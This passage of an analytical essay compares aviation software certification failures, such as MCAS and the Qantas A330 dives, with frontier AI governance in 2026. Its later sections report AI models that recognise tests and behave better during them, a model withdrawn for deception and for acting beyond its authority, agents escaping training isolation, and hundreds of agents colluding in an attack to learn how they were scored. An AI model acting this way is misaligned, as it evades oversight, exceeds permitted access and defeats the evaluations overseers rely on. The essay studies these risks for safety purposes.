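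The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) described the cause in *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007). The unit that measures the aircraft's motion contains six accelerometers, so that it can keep working if one fails. Number 5 failed in June 2001. Most failed accelerometers read zero, but this one gave high readings, and the software correctly stopped using it. The unit recorded the failure in a maintenance memory, but the software did not check that memory when it started up, so after the power was turned off and on again, it no longer treated number 5 as faulty. This had no effect until number 6 failed four years later and the software started using number 5 again.

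The error had been in every version of the software. In one early version, other functions happened to suppress its effects. A revision in December 1998, meant to make the unit easier to repair, changed those functions and exposed the error again. Nobody knew that the old functions had been suppressing its effects.

Boeing and the unit's manufacturer had tested all the navigation software's features. None of the tests combined a high reading from a failed sensor with a restart and a second failure, because the requirements behind the tests did not include that combination. Four other units of the same type had each lost two accelerometers without giving false readings.

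The aircraft's flight-control computers limited the upset. For some measurements, they compared the unit's values with those from a separate backup and used the middle value. Boeing had added this comparison to moderate false outputs from the unit, and kept it even after analysis and testing indicated that such outputs could not occur.

Within a month the FAA ordered airlines to go back to the version that suppressed the error. The manufacturer produced a corrected version that November and tested it by making several parts fail and then cycling the power. Boeing also gave 777 pilots a checklist for unreliable airspeed. Its other aircraft already had one, but Boeing had left it out for the 777 because the design was supposed to prevent the problem.

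### Spikes 1.2 seconds apart

Three years later, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air-data units began sending brief false readings. Two minutes later the flight-control computers pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder dive followed within three minutes. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, and the crew diverted to an airfield at Learmonth.

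The false readings that mattered were of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the computers normally averaged the values from the first two units. If one of those values differed sharply from the others, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike and for most patterns of spikes, but failed when a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers stopped relying on the remembered value.

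Airbus had developed the system in 1991 and 1992 with peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests. None of these revealed the problem, because the engineers had not fully considered what frequent spikes from one unit could do. The computers apparently did what their designers had specified, so the case fits Rushby's argument. The air-data unit's failure remains partly unexplained. It sometimes attached the label for one measurement to the value of another. The investigators thought a software bug was an unlikely trigger, but they could not rule out a high-energy particle striking a chip.

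The ATSB also compared the accident with the numerical limits. It thought that a worse outcome from this flaw was very unlikely, so the failure condition was hazardous, not catastrophic. This was the only known dive of its kind in over 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the investigators judged this to be within the acceptable range. The limit for a hazardous condition is 10⁻⁷. But one event gives a very imprecise estimate. With 95 per cent confidence, the record shows only that the rate was below about

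4.7 ÷ 28 million ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

which is slightly above the limit. Airbus did not rely on the favourable comparison. It gave pilots a procedure for the same fault and then redesigned the algorithm, while the unit's manufacturer improved its ability to detect false data.

### A counter that ran out

In a 2015 airworthiness directive, the FAA warned that a Boeing 787 powered continuously for 248 days could lose all its alternating current (FAA, 2015). A software counter in each of the aircraft's four generator control units would overflow, and all four units would go into a failsafe mode at the same moment. The crew might then lose control of the aircraft.

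The figure of 248 days is almost certainly a sign of how the counter worked. A signed 32-bit counter can reach about 2.1 billion, and if it counts hundredths of a second it gets there in

2³¹ ÷ (100 × 86,400) ≈ 248.6 days.

Having four units gave no protection against this fault, because they ran the same program and airlines would normally power them up together. The word "failsafe" was also wrong for the aircraft as a whole, since it may be safe for one faulty generator to shut itself down, but not for all four to do so during a landing.

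Test coverage would not have exposed the fault, because the instruction that advances such a counter runs correctly in every test shorter than eight months. The FAA did not say in its notice whether any requirement covered how long the units had to run, but this was probably an implementation error, since engineers normally choose a counter's size during detailed design or coding.

Boeing found the problem itself, according to IndustryWeek's *FAA Warns Boeing 787 Bug Could Shut Off Aircraft Power*. The FAA first required airlines to switch the power off periodically. In 2018, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* replaced that requirement with an order to install new software.

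### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air over the Gulf of Mexico when its nose dropped. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice by the French accident investigation agency BEA, the drop lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened as control passed from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) to another. The aircraft lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the official account reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of American investigations.

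A month later Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. AirInsight reported that the vulnerability affected one type of ELAC running software version L104. European and American regulators issued emergency directives the same day, and airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before their next passenger flight. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) put the number of aircraft at around 6,000. On newer aircraft, the repair essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most. Some older aircraft needed new hardware.

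New software can make a computer more vulnerable to radiation. A particle can flip a bit in the hardware whatever program is running, but the software affects how much that matters. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that aircraft mainly rely on several channels making the same calculation and outvoting the one that goes wrong. Programs can add their own protection. When he worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, his team kept three copies of each critical value, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it. He suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not check, without enough of this protection in the software, but he says that outsiders can only guess.

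American investigators are still investigating, and describe the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor. In July 2026 EASA replaced its emergency directive with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which allows airlines to fit other approved versions as well as the old one. EASA still calls Airbus's technical assessment preliminary, and describes the worst case as an elevator movement that could exceed what the aircraft's structure can withstand.

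If Daniels is right, either the new function had no written requirement to withstand a flipped bit, or it had one and the design failed to meet it. No evidence published so far shows which. The A320 family had flown very few of its hours with L104, so its long service record provided little evidence about the new version.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which make its nose rise more readily when the angle of attack is already high. To make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the flight-control software. MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor showed a high angle of attack.

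MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees, and only if the aircraft was also in a hard manoeuvre at high speed, which a second kind of sensor had to confirm. After flight tests showed that the aircraft needed similar help at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the second sensor, which would not have registered anything unusual in slow flight. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. Two activations that the pilots did not counter would move the stabiliser to about its limit. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

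On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who could not control the aircraft. All 189 people on board died. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault and survived by cutting off electric power to the stabiliser.

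Boeing and the FAA then told pilots to cut the power to the stabiliser motor. On 10 March 2019 the sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, and the crew cut the power. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back with the hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

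#### How the hazard was classified

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it should not. Boeing classified this as a major failure condition in normal flight, two classes below catastrophic, because it expected pilots to recognise the movement, oppose it and, if necessary, cut power to the stabiliser's motor. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would react within a few seconds.

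The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that assumption in September 2019. Boeing had tested it in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, but had not simulated the failed sensor that would cause the movement. On the accident flights, the sensor's bad readings also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' instruments show different speeds and altitudes, so the crews had to find the cause among these alarms. They had little reason to suspect MCAS, since Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

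The classification mattered because the rule against single points of failure applies to catastrophic conditions. For a condition classified as only major, one sensor was acceptable, and the safety assessment needed less detailed analysis of how the failure might arise.

An example with invented figures shows how much the estimated crash rate depended on assumptions about the pilots. Suppose a sensor failure triggers MCAS once in a million flight hours, a tenth of the limit for a major condition. If one crew in 1,000 then lost control, the crash rate would be 10⁻⁹ per hour, the limit for a catastrophic condition. If one crew in four lost control, the same sensor and software would produce a crash rate 250 times that limit.

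After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated in December 2018 that, without a correction, the fleet might suffer about 15 fatal accidents during its lifetime. An "extremely improbable" failure is one that is not expected to happen even once during a fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

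#### Who was checking

The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to a unit of Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Rushby had compared a related arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had described the function in pieces across several documents, and reviewers could not evaluate the complete function from any one of them. Boeing also had not updated all of the documents when it made MCAS stronger. The House committee found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor.

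Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it back into service in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than a few degrees. It acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

#### Whether DO-178C failed

Nobody has found a programming error in MCAS that explains the crashes. It pushed the nose down when the selected sensor read high, as it was supposed to. DO-178C is meant to ensure that software implements the requirements given to it, so its defenders can fairly say that the standard worked. Stricter testing would only have confirmed that MCAS behaved as required. The mistakes came earlier, when engineers chose the sensor, classified the hazard and predicted what pilots would do, so changing the software standard would not have corrected them.

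Critics find this defence more alarming than a bug would have been. Passengers' safety depends on the whole system, and software that correctly carries out a dangerous instruction does not protect them. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the aircraft had complied with the regulations. The House committee answered that when a compliant aircraft model crashes twice in less than five months, the regulatory system is fundamentally flawed.

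The two positions are compatible because they concern different things. But the critics' point matters more for anyone who uses aviation as a precedent. Approving software without a failure rate is reasonable only if other engineers have analysed the hazards properly. Holloway's reading of DO-178C depends on that analysis, but the engineers on the 737 MAX had not done it properly.

Meeting Russell's demand for quantified proof would not have been enough by itself either. Boeing could have justified a very low bound on how often MCAS would act wrongly and still have been mistaken about what would happen when it did. The bound would have had to cover crashes, which also depended on how startled pilots behaved, and there was much less evidence about that.

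Like MCAS, the 737 MAX's display software was at fault. Boeing had intended every MAX to warn its crew when the two sensors disagreed. The warning did not work on most of the fleet because the display software had wrongly linked it to an optional indicator that most airlines had not bought. Boeing acknowledged in 2019 that this software did not meet its requirements. Boeing's engineers had noticed the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in a later update. Indonesia's investigators listed the missing warning among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash.

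### A reactor safeguard that blocked itself

Nuclear plants offer fewer public cases, partly because they have fewer digital safety systems. The best known comes from Turkey Point in Florida, where two reactors shared some safety equipment. If such a plant loses grid power, devices called load sequencers connect pumps and other equipment to the emergency generators one after another, because starting everything at once would overload the generators.

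In November 1994, during a test, one of the sequencers failed to respond to a signal that the other reactor needed emergency cooling. The utility traced the failure to the sequencer's self-testing software, which regularly simulated emergencies to check the equipment. The software was supposed to stop a simulation as soon as a real signal arrived. In some test modes, if the signal came late enough, the software ended the simulation but kept blocking the real response. All four sequencers at the plant had the same fault.

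The utility told the NRC that the mistake arose during detailed design of the logic, and that verification had not been thorough enough to find it. By the rule used here, this was an implementation error. The sequencers were meant to respond to real signals at any time. Nobody was hurt, because the fault appeared in a test rather than an emergency, and the utility could turn off the automatic self-testing until it had corrected the software. The case supports the NRC's later advice that self-checking should not make a safety system more complex.

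In 2008 the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, reviewed more than 300 events involving digital equipment at American nuclear plants, spanning about two decades. It concluded that software had been no more troublesome than other sources of common-cause failure. That is mildly reassuring, but most of the equipment was not part of a safety system, and safety systems rarely have to act. If 100 safety systems each faced two real demands a year for ten years and never failed, those 2,000 demands would support, with 95 per cent confidence, only the claim that the probability of failure on demand was below about 1.5 × 10⁻³.

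### Testing Rushby's conclusion

| Case | What went wrong | Where the mistake probably entered | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777, 2005 | The program used a failed sensor again after a restart | Requirements that missed a combination of failures, or the design of the algorithm | Comparison with a backup unit |
| Airbus A330, 2008 | The computers accepted a badly timed false reading | Requirements | The command was short |
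| Boeing 787, 2015 | A counter could overflow in all four units | Detailed design or code | Boeing found it first |
| 737 MAX, MCAS | One bad sensor could push the nose down repeatedly | Requirements and hazard classification | Nothing, on two flights |
| 737 MAX, warning | Most aircraft did not warn of disagreeing sensors | Implementation | Little |
| Airbus A320, 2025 | Radiation may have corrupted flight-control data | Not established | The autopilot |
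| Turkey Point, 1994 | Self-testing blocked a real signal | Detailed design | It appeared in a test |

Rushby's conclusion holds up well for the most harmful cases. The requirements were at fault in the A330 dives and in MCAS, which together account for all the deaths and most of the injuries in the table. He also cites a Boeing 747 whose leading-edge slats, which help the wing produce lift at low speed, retracted during take-off in 2009 because of false signals from the thrust reversers. Such failures arise from interactions between systems, where a requirement that looks sensible for one system can be dangerous for the other.

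His stronger claim, that no failures of flight software come from programming errors, now looks overstated. The 737 MAX warning is the clearest exception, since Boeing itself said the software did not meet its requirements. The 787 counter never failed in flight, so it does not strictly contradict him, but it shows that such errors can pass certification and reach every aircraft of a type.

The 777 failure is hard to classify. The ATSB described a software error in an algorithm, but also found that the requirements behind the tests had not covered the situation. Somebody must have intended the unit to keep ignoring a failed sensor after a restart, but that intention counts as a requirement only if someone wrote it down. Much of the apparent agreement that requirements are to blame may rest on judgements like this one.

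### What public incidents hide

Developers check programs against written requirements, so the mistakes that survive tend to be in the requirements, even if most of the original mistakes were in the code. Suppose developers make 1,000 mistakes in the code and 50 in the requirements, and verification finds 99.9 per cent of the coding mistakes but only half of the requirements mistakes. One coding mistake and 25 requirements mistakes then reach service. Requirements mistakes make up 96 per cent of those that remain, although they were less than 5 per cent of the original total. Checking the code removed 999 mistakes, but someone who saw only the failures might conclude that it was a waste of effort.

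Public reports also omit failures that did no harm because something else compensated for them. The air-data unit that caused the Qantas dives had sent similar false readings on the same aircraft in 2006, with no effect on its flight path. Daniels's landing-gear software counted how often it found corrupted data, and he suspects that radiation flips bits quite often at cruising altitude, though he does not know the actual rate. Unlike a list of upsets, records like these could show how close ordinary flights come to trouble.

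Injuries bring a failure to public attention, and they depend a good deal on luck. At least 60 passengers on the Qantas flight were seated without their belts fastened. If every passenger had been belted in, the same two-second command might have led to only a technical bulletin, and far fewer people would know about the 1.2-second gap.

The public record therefore probably exaggerates the share of faults that come from requirements, and it certainly understates the number of failures. It is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often failures occur.

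### When nobody can write the requirements

Conventional verification seems to be good at removing errors that violate written requirements. It can check little of a runway detector's desired behaviour, because so much of that behaviour is defined only by the training examples.

Any situation missing from the examples could then cause a failure like the one the Qantas spikes caused. Airbus's engineers understood their algorithm completely and could have worked out on paper what a second spike would do, if anyone had thought of it. With a neural network, even someone who thinks of the situation usually has to run a test to find out what the network will do.

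Changes to a neural network are also harder to see than changes to conventional software. Boeing's engineers knew they had raised the MCAS limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and the safety assessment still did not reflect the change. Retraining can alter a network's behavior in ways nobody chose, so a reviewer may have no new number to question.

The most useful precedent is probably the comparison that Boeing kept in the 777. It needed only a second source of data, so it limited the upset even though nobody had predicted the fault. Rushby suggests a similar defence against flawed requirements, a simple monitor that checks during flight whether the aircraft meets its main safety requirements. These requirements are fewer than those in a full description of what the software should do, and easier to write. An engineer who cannot specify a runway in pixels can still require that the aircraft never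 descend below a safe height away from an airport.

Such a monitor needs its own trustworthy measurement, which MCAS lacked, and it works only if someone has classified the danger correctly. It also has to be simple, because software that checks a system can make it fail, as the self-test software did to the sequencers at Turkey Point.

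## What carries over to frontier AI

Flight software is exempt from proving a failure rate, but it is also subject to hazard analysis, independent checks, an authority that can refuse approval, and investigations of what goes wrong. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, would need similar safeguards to justify the same exemption. In late 2026, they have some of these safeguards, but they control most of the ones they have.

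### The rules in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest legal duties. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it write a safety framework and a report on each model, but set their own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply. It covers the company's released models and, in some cases, models it uses only internally.

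Illinois went further than other American states in 2026 with SB 315. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, review it every year, and justify any material change within 30 days (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028 they must also have an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own protocols. The law firm Akerman notes that the act does not, on its face, let Illinois decide which models are good or bad.

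The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is not a law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page in which six companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The accord does not specify a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

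Developers also have their own frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve in an early edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it must also minimize them sufficiently during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026.

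None of these documents sets a maximum probability of disaster. Like DO-178C, they mostly govern process, so Russell's critics could fairly say that AI regulation has followed aviation's example. But RTCA and EUROCAE wrote the objectives in DO-178C, and a manufacturer cannot drop one for convenience. An AI developer largely writes its own objectives, so an Illinois auditor could find that the developer had fully complied with a weak framework. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, accepts that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", and in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) he asks Congress for mandatory safety requirements and independent assessment.

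### How the supports compare

| Support | Aircraft software | Frontier AI in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny graded by consequence | The worst failure condition determines the software level | Capability thresholds determine the safeguards | An agreed amount of evidence for each threshold |
| Written requirements | Engineers trace them to code and tests | Safety frameworks and rules about particular behaviour | A full description of correct behaviour |
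| Independent verification | People other than the author check the work, and the authority reviews it | Pilot assessments, and annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | A common standard for what auditors should find |
| Configuration control | The developer tracks every change and can rebuild the program | Illinois requires a new report for a substantially modified model | A way to see what retraining changed |
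| Incident reporting | Mandatory, with official investigations | Mandatory in the EU, and in Illinois from 2027 | An investigator with legal powers |
| Slow design change | New generations come 10 to 20 years apart | New versions can come weeks apart | Time to learn from one version before the next |
| Power to refuse approval | The authority must approve the aircraft first | No general requirement for approval | An outside body that can say no before release |

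Capability thresholds are a sensible substitute for severity classes when a developer does not know where people will use its model. But a threshold for cyberattacks indicates what an attacker could do with a model, not what would happen if the model made a mistake in a particular hospital. The hospital would have to work that out itself, knowing much less about the model than Boeing knows about its own flight controls.

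Developers can write some requirements for a general-purpose model. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more deceptive than its predecessor and often exceeded its authority. It went ahead with tasks without asking the user and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the decision in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A tester can easily check whether a model asked for permission, but whether it should have asked depends on the task, and nobody can list every task people will give it.

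The same case shows why configuration control is only partly useful. A model's weights are a file that a developer can archive and identify exactly. OpenAI knew which model it was testing, but it had to run tests to discover that further training had made the model less honest. It had planned to release the model about a month after its predecessor.

AI does have one advantage over aviation here, because popular models accumulate experience quickly. Suppose a model handles 100 million conversations a day. After 30 days without a dangerous failure, the usual formula gives, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate of at most

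3 ÷ 3 billion = 10⁻⁹ per conversation.

That would take an airliner fleet decades. But somebody would have to recognise every dangerous failure among three billion conversations, and a crash is much easier to notice than a failure such as useful advice to a terrorist. The figure would also be weak evidence about agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), because conversations are a poor sample of what agents do.

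Outside checking has begun on a small scale. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a pilot in which their staff assess its models from inside the company. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In a later post, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but objects that the assessors get much less access than employees have, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised them the same access. He also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The Illinois audits are supposed to check this, but won't do so for another year.

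The largest gap is that no authority can refuse approval. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but only once the model is on the market. Illinois can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. These are small sums for a company that trains frontier models. The federal government has a voluntary scheme for examining models before release. It asks for a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the government was not publishing its rules for frontier models.

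For now, an AI developer has to decide for itself whether to hold back its own product. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that it also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". These decisions delayed the company's work and cost it money, so its internal controls evidently affect what it does. But a competitor could gain from OpenAI's caution, and OpenAI complains that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. An aircraft manufacturer doesn't have this problem, because its competitors need approval too.

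### Safety cases before training

Safety cases could partly replace a common standard, because they require the developer to argue explicitly that its system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to training, proposing that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that one for an AI model is hard to make as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

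OpenAI's guidelines for AI training safety call for evidence about how training shapes the model's behaviour, how well the developer has isolated it from other systems, and how quickly people will notice if it misbehaves. Someone else on the team then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond. The case next goes to senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the training run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alarm during training, the run stops automatically. These details come from 卜's article for a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

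The dissent is a good idea, because a similar challenge might have exposed the Nimrod's worthless safety case before the crash. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, whereas a British nuclear operator has to satisfy an outside regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation.

Training may be a better subject for a safety case than release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case covers a system "in a given context". A released model is used in millions of contexts, whereas a training run takes place on computers the developer controls. The developer can make a specific claim about that run, such as that the model cannot reach the internet, and engineers can try to refute it.

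That claim had just failed at OpenAI, where earlier in September an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow all of them and still have no safety case for releasing the model. Mowshowitz wants every item implemented but doubts that together they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries in particular about arguments that work through a list of known risks. An aircraft's hazard assessment can also miss risks, but its engineers have decades of accidents to help them complete the list.

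By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. To test the isolation, it has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

Around the start of December, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed extending the principle to the whole industry. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they left open who would enforce this. They suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's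 chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A perplexity threshold would be a poor trigger by itself, since a model could become much more dangerous without crossing it.

### Models that recognise tests

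A test predicts how a system will behave in use only if the system behaves the same way during the test. A pitch-control program cannot distinguish a test rig from an aircraft unless somebody programs it to. Volkswagen's engineers did something like this with software in diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A frontier model may recognise a test even if nobody intended it to, because its training data include a lot about how people test AI.

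In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as hiding information that a user would want. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and the test results alone cannot show how much.

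The effect on statistical testing can be severe. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those, but fails with probability f whenever it does not suspect a test. The failure rate that testers see is then

(1 − r) × f.

If a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and passes all of those, but would fail one real task in 100, it fails only one test in 1,000. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that a model fails fewer than one real task in 1,000 takes 4,600 tests without a failure if it recognises none of them, and 460,000 if it recognises 99 per cent. If it recognises all of them, no number of tests is enough. Testers also have to know what share of tests the model recognises, and it may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

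Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track how often a model recognises tests and set a level at which they stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They should also hide the model's reasoning from the automated graders that reward it in training, so that it doesn't learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. This makes the reasoning more useful as evidence, but an assessor still has to trust that it reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

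Records of real use avoid part of the problem, because models have less reason to suspect a test. One of the claims Apollo will examine in its pilot is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during the company's internal work. This evidence is closer to an aircraft's service history than to a laboratory result, but it covers only the subversion that monitors or investigators detect.

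### Failures that cannot be repeated

The aviation industry also learns from its accidents, as it did from the 737 MAX crashes. Nobody could learn from human extinction, and people who survived a permanent loss of control over AI would be unable to correct the mistake.

Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this limit. They value resilience, the ability to recover from a failure and learn from it, especially for new technologies. But they say it does not apply directly to systems that are "too important to fail", where the harm would be existential or irreversible. For existential risks they suggest a threshold of 10⁻¹², a thousand times stricter than aviation's, though they call such figures speculative. Showing by testing that a system meets this threshold would take about three trillion trials without a failure, even at 95 per cent confidence. Such a system also could not earn trust gradually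 in service, as a new airliner can, because the first failure to reveal a mistake could cause irreversible harm.

This is the strongest reason not to carry aviation's practice over unchanged. It applies only to systems that could plausibly cause such a disaster, and people disagree about which those are. A model that helps a hospital write letters can fail much like other software, and its developer can correct it in much the same way.

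### The incident investigations of 2026

Even where the worst failure is irreversible, smaller failures may come first. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using resilience methods to detect near misses early enough to impose controls. Developers and regulators can learn something from the incidents of 2026.

The most thorough public example is METR's investigation of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

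This is the kind of information that aviation investigators look for. It refuted the assumption that the agents could not communicate, and OpenAI now tests for that kind of communication when it attacks its own systems. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every internal use in which models have access to tools. Aviation accident reports can lead to design changes in much the same way. The repair was incomplete, since another agent reached the public chatbot two months later. First repairs in aviation sometimes fail too, as the second 737 MAX crash showed.

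The attack also shows the danger of common-cause failure. Hundreds of agents went wrong together, much as the four identical generator controllers on the 787 would have. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A defending model trained much like the model it monitors may share its weaknesses.

METR cannot compel a company to hand over its records, so it is not yet the equivalent of an official accident investigator. OpenAI also recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. According to Mowshowitz, the three had been closely involved with METR's report, and he fears that the dismissals, justified or not, will discourage other employees from helping investigators.

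Mandatory reporting will help from 2027, when developers must tell Illinois about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A useful record would also include harmless failures, like the false readings on the Qantas A330 two years before the dives. Mowshowitz similarly wants OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, but he does not find this requirement in its guidelines.

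Even a complete record would measure some barriers much better than others. Suppose agents escape from their isolated environments ten times a year, and monitoring stops nine of those escapes before they do damage. Investigators could estimate both figures within a few years. To keep the chance of an irreversible disaster below one in 100 million a year, the more lenient of Russell's limits, the remaining protections would have to fail on fewer than one in 100 million of the escapes that monitoring misses. With only one such escape a year, nobody could verify that rate from incidents. The developer would need another reason to trust those protections, such as a design simple enough for engineers to understand completely.
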